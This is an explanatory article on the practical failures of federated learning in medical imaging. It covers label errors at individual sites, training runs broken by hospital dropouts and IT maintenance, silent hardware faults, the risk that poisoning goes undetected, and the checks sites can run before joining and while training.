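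Wrong outlines were harder to find than broken connections. The organisers could correct them during training only if the errors visibly lowered the shared model's overall score. They found subtler errors after training, by looking for sites where the model did unusually badly. One was Site 48, whose dataset of 46 patients contained wrong outlines. The model's scores there had differed clearly from the federation's average during training, but the organisers were checking scores by hand and missed the difference. Pati and colleagues now recommend automatic alerts.

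A low score at one site can also reflect errors in its test data rather than in the model's output. Each site kept a fifth of its patients for testing, and Site 48's test outlines probably contained the same kinds of error as its training outlines, so the model may have lost points for drawing some tumours correctly.

Pati and colleagues present this as evidence that federated learning is robust to poor data, but it supports a narrower conclusion because Site 48 held only 0.8% of the patients at the 49 sites. With sites weighted by patient count, it could hardly have moved the model. The same mistake at one of ten equally sized hospitals would have about twelve times the weight. Pati and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how much better the model would have been without Site 48, because it was never retrained with that site excluded.

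FeTS also provides real data to compare with the simulated dropouts. An interim model used 2,471 patients from 35 sites. Adding the other sites more than doubled the data but did not significantly improve performance on patients from outside the federation. Losing many sites would therefore probably have reduced average accuracy only slightly, but this comparison does not show the effect of losing the only site that treats some unusual kind of patient.

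### One outline in ten

*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that the same network held later. In one part, the organisers sent 41 finished models to 32 institutions, which tested them on data from their own patients. No training took place over the network, but the organisers got a closer look at the labels than they had in the original federation.

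After the competition, 16 institutions were able to share 1,201 of their test cases. One organiser looked through them and found major errors in 125, or 10.4%. Some outlines were empty or little more than noise, some scans appeared twice, and software had misaligned others. In 43 cases the outline of the growing tumour included blood, possibly because both look bright on a scan taken after an injection of contrast agent.

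In most poisoning experiments, a few clients have very bad data and the rest have perfect data. Here, the errors were spread across the institutions, with a median of five bad cases at each. If every hospital sometimes labels blood as tumour, no update stands out, so robust aggregation offers little protection.

Removing the 125 cases hardly changed the models' scores. Zenk and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contained similar errors. A model that has learned to outline blood as tumour is not penalised for it when the test outline contains the same error.

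Shared tools could spread such errors. In the original federation, sites could start from automatic outlines produced by the same three programs and correct them by hand. This saves radiologists a lot of work, but an error that tired radiologists tend to overlook could appear at dozens of sites at once.

The figure of one in ten is only a rough guide to other federations. It rests on one person's inspection of cases from institutions that were able to share them, and a stricter or more lenient reader would have counted differently. (Zenk and colleagues did not count a further 46 cases in which the correct boundary is a matter of opinion.)

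Labels can be misleading even when everyone follows the instructions. In 2020, twenty institutions on four continents trained EXAM, a model that predicts how much oxygen a patient with suspected COVID-19 will need. The label was the oxygen treatment each patient later received. Early in the pandemic, doctors gave many patients high-flow oxygen as a precaution, so the label partly reflected local habits. Comparing hospitals would not have revealed this if most of them shared the habit.

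EXAM's developers could not investigate most of its mistakes, because they had no access to most hospitals' data. They examined errors at one hospital outside the federation. In one case, many values were missing from the patient's record. In another, some values were missing and the patient had moved during the X-ray.

### Backups, drivers and idle machines

In most simulations of dropouts, the server averages the updates it receives and continues, but real software may tolerate dropouts less well. Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, report on RACOON, a network of all 38 German university hospitals. Six of them trained a model to outline signs of disease on lung CT scans. When a hospital went offline, the whole run could fail, and the others had to wait for a restart.

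Errors were frequent at first. Some came from mismatched graphics processor drivers. Others occurred when nothing was broken, because hospital IT staff were doing routine maintenance, such as nightly backups of the virtual machines used for training.

The RACOON model trained for 1,000 rounds, and each round needed all six hospitals. If every hospital had been available 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of finishing without an interruption would have been $0.999^{6000}$, or about 0.25%. Bujotzek and colleagues therefore save checkpoints. Before restarting a failed run, they check each hospital's logs and confirm that its checkpoint and computing resources are available.

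They found that their least effective remedy was long video calls in which engineers and hospital staff looked for faults together. The most effective was a ready-made virtual machine that hospitals with restricted internet access could install offline. Slow sites still caused delays because faster sites had to wait for them to finish.

Testing finished models was also difficult. In the brain-tumour competition, setup took several weeks, even though the organisers first tried the software at a few sites and ran a compatibility test at every site. Technical problems kept five of the 32 institutions from running all the models. Several had graphics processors incompatible with models converted from an earlier competition. Models built on a software package the organisers had recommended ran everywhere.

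The 2026 review *Federated learning in cancer imaging* mentions a study of skin cancer slides in which each experiment took several days because the images were large and some clients had slower computers. The researchers also put considerable effort into configuring the network and keeping logs.

These delays do not necessarily change what the model learns, but differences in labelling do. Three of the six RACOON hospitals drew their outlines by hand, and the other three corrected outlines made by a program. Bujotzek and colleagues discovered the difference by counting the separate patches in each outline, since the program's outlines had more of them. They blame a specification that was not detailed enough and think the mixed labelling made the model worse. Adding hospitals to the federation did not always improve the model.

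RACOON also gave every hospital the same weight, regardless of how many patients it had. This stops one large hospital from dominating, but it gives a small hospital with faulty outlines a sixth of the total weight. Under equal weights, Site 48 would have had about 2% of the weight in the FeTS model instead of 0.8%.

### A worse model at a hospital with nothing wrong

Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, trained a model on 512 MRI cases at three sites: the drug company Roche and academic medical centres in Switzerland and Germany. The model outlines brain damage caused by multiple sclerosis. The table compares it with a model that Roche trained on its own data alone. Both models were tested on the same 44 cases from Roche.

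| Measure | Trained by Roche alone | Trained by all three sites |
|---|---|---|
| Dice score | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Share of the damage found | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The federated model found more of the damage but also marked more healthy tissue, which lowered the Dice score from 0.88 to 0.80. A likely cause is that the Swiss centre held 65% of the training cases, so the weighted mean mainly followed its scans. An engineer at Roche who saw only the lower score might have suspected a bad update from another site, which is less likely. For Roche, the model trained alone was better by the main measure, although the federated model may cope better with scans from elsewhere.

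Hindawi and colleagues also tried letting each site make more than one pass through its data per round. The model suddenly became much worse. They suspect that the sites' models had drifted too far apart to average, as the theory of heterogeneity predicts. Going back to one pass fixed the problem, though from the server's side it would have looked much like a fault.

### Processors, drones and cars

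The hardware problems in these reports were all obvious, because a run stopped or a model would not start. Silent data corruption gives no such sign. For example, a processor with a small manufacturing defect may return the wrong product for certain pairs of numbers without reporting an error. Error-correcting memory doesn't help, because the result is already wrong when it is stored. To find such processors, a data centre operator can run calculations with known answers on every machine and count the machines that fail.

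A rate obtained this way is hard to apply to a drone or a car because it describes server processors in cooled rooms with a steady power supply. A drone's processor may run at low voltage to save energy, and a car's may start at −20 °C and later sit in the sun. Data centres can also test their machines regularly and replace bad ones, while a defective chip may stay in a car for years. Nor does the rate show how many updates are damaged, since a processor counted as defective might fail only on a rare kind of calculation that training never uses.

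The size of the federation matters as much as the defect rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one computer in 1,000 has such a defect. The chance that at least one of ten hospital servers is affected is about 1%. In a fleet of 5,000 cars, the chance is above 99%, and the average number of defective cars is five. If the server samples 100 cars per round, roughly one round in ten includes at least one defective car. Taking a plain mean over the 100 cars dilutes small errors but not enormous ones.

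The hospital reports can't fill this gap for vehicles and robots. Hospital computers stay in one place with technicians nearby, and the same few machines take part in every round. The 96 phone-packing robots described earlier give a better idea of what breaks on a working fleet, but they sent recordings to shared servers, so their record covers lost working time but not faulty updates. A useful report on a federated fleet would have to state how many vehicles trained on the road, how many updates the server rejected, and what mechanics found when they examined the vehicles that sent the rejected updates. Simulations can't provide the mechanics' findings.

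### Why an attack could go unnoticed

Neither FeTS nor RACOON reported deliberate poisoning of the training. The RACOON guide uses the term "malicious data" for invalid samples that passed the automatic checks and were found only because the model performed poorly at certain hospitals. The remedy was to inspect the data by hand, and nothing in the guide's account suggests tampering.

This is weak evidence that federations are safe, partly because a federation could have no attackers by chance, or have some that nobody notices. If one site in twenty were an attacker, a federation of 49 sites chosen at random would have an 8% chance of containing none. If only one attacker in ten were noticed, half of all sites could be attackers and the chance of noticing none would also be 8%.

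The case of Site 48 suggests that attacks could be missed. Its outlines were wrong by accident and nobody tried to hide them, yet the organisers found the problem only after training. A backdoor would be harder to find because it barely affects ordinary scores, especially as the organisers cannot see the hospitals' records or tell from the averaged model what each hospital contributed.

A hospital that finds 46 wrong outlines may also be unable to tell whether an intruder or a badly trained assistant drew them. It has little reason to announce that it suspects an intruder, so it might record an attack as poor data quality.

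Sites in these federations were also chosen partly because people trusted them. Pati and colleagues relied on personal contact to establish participants' identities, and on encrypted connections and protected hardware. Hindawi and colleagues gave each site a secret token and let it approve every program that ran on its data. They considered the remaining risk of an attack minimal. Such measures keep strangers out and make it harder to alter an update on its way to the server. They don't help if an intruder takes over a computer that holds a valid token, and they don't detect false labels.

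### Checking a site before it joins

Hospitals' existing checks are good at catching broken files. In the multiple sclerosis study, software at each site measured the noise in every scan, looked for artefacts and missing parts of the brain, and confirmed that image points were 0.9 to 1.1 mm apart. It also compared brain size on two scans of the same patient. The RACOON software checks each scan's dimensions and orientation, the number of labels, and whether an outline belongs to the scan it is attached to.

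Swapped diagnosis codes would pass every one of these tests. The images would be sharp, and the number of labels would be right.

Comparing the results of a site's local model with those of the shared model can catch some problems that the file checks miss. GovTech's *data readiness*, guidance from the Singapore government's technology agency, advises each participant to train and test a model on its own data before federated training starts. This shows whether the site's data can support the task and gives engineers a baseline for judging the shared model later. The table shows how they might interpret the two results.

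| Site's own model, tested at the site | Shared model, tested at the site | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | No sign of a problem, though a backdoor or an error common to all sites would look the same |
| Good | Poor | Swapped codes, different labelling habits or unusual patients |
| Poor | Good | Too few records to train a good model alone |
| Poor | Poor | Random label errors, damaged images or a difficult task |

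A hospital that has consistently swapped two codes falls into the second row because its own model learns the swap and its test records also contain it. A cancer centre whose patients differ from those at the other sites falls into the same row. The comparison can't distinguish these two cases, but engineers can use it to identify which site to call, and a radiologist there can determine the cause by looking at a few dozen scans.

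GovTech also advises recording the data format version, the validation result and any known exceptions before a site joins a test with representative data. The site should approve the description of its own dataset. This takes little effort, and in RACOON, a note that three hospitals had used a program to draw their outlines could have spared the researchers some investigation.

Ellrott and colleagues recommend a rehearsal where two sites start with public or synthetic data that the team has planted with faults, such as missing values, added noise or a different mix of patients at one site. They suggest putting NaN values in only one of the two datasets, which would show at once whether the server lets them through. The team knows what it planted, so it can work out what share of the faults its checks find. This is impossible with real hospital data because nobody knows the total number of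 faults.

### Watching the sites during training

For training on real records, Ellrott and colleagues suggest that sites share summary statistics and charts instead of the records. The patch count that exposed the different outlines in RACOON, for example, shows how a hospital labels its scans without revealing any of them. A sudden change in the share of malignant diagnoses could indicate that a software migration has swapped two codes. If the two diagnoses are equally common, though, the swap leaves their shares unchanged, so this statistic can't detect it.

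They also advise measuring the model's performance separately for each site and patient group, and stopping aggregation if the differences exceed a limit set in advance. This would probably have drawn attention to Site 48 much earlier. But the limit has to allow for sites with few test cases. The German centre in the multiple sclerosis study had only ten, so a fall in one case's Dice score from 0.8 to 0.2 would have lowered the centre's average by 0.06. Ellrott and colleagues therefore want the scores reported with confidence intervals.

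Pati and colleagues suggest running the alerts on the sites' own computers to avoid leaking information about patients. An alert could then prompt a hospital to review the cases on which the model failed. Relying on the hospital's cooperation is reasonable when the cause is an honest mistake, but an intruder who controlled the computer could switch the alert off.

When a check finds a problem, the team needs to know which data and which program produced the current model. Ellrott and colleagues recommend storing the version numbers of both with every trained model. If performance drops after a hospital updates its records, the team can compare the versions before and after. They also advise rehearsing a return to an earlier checkpoint and agreeing beforehand on what would trigger it.

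Rolling back to an earlier model requires a saved copy of it. The system in the multiple sclerosis study kept only the parameters from the final round. If one of the three sites had sent bad updates from round 30 onwards, the team could have excluded it but would have had to restart training from the beginning.
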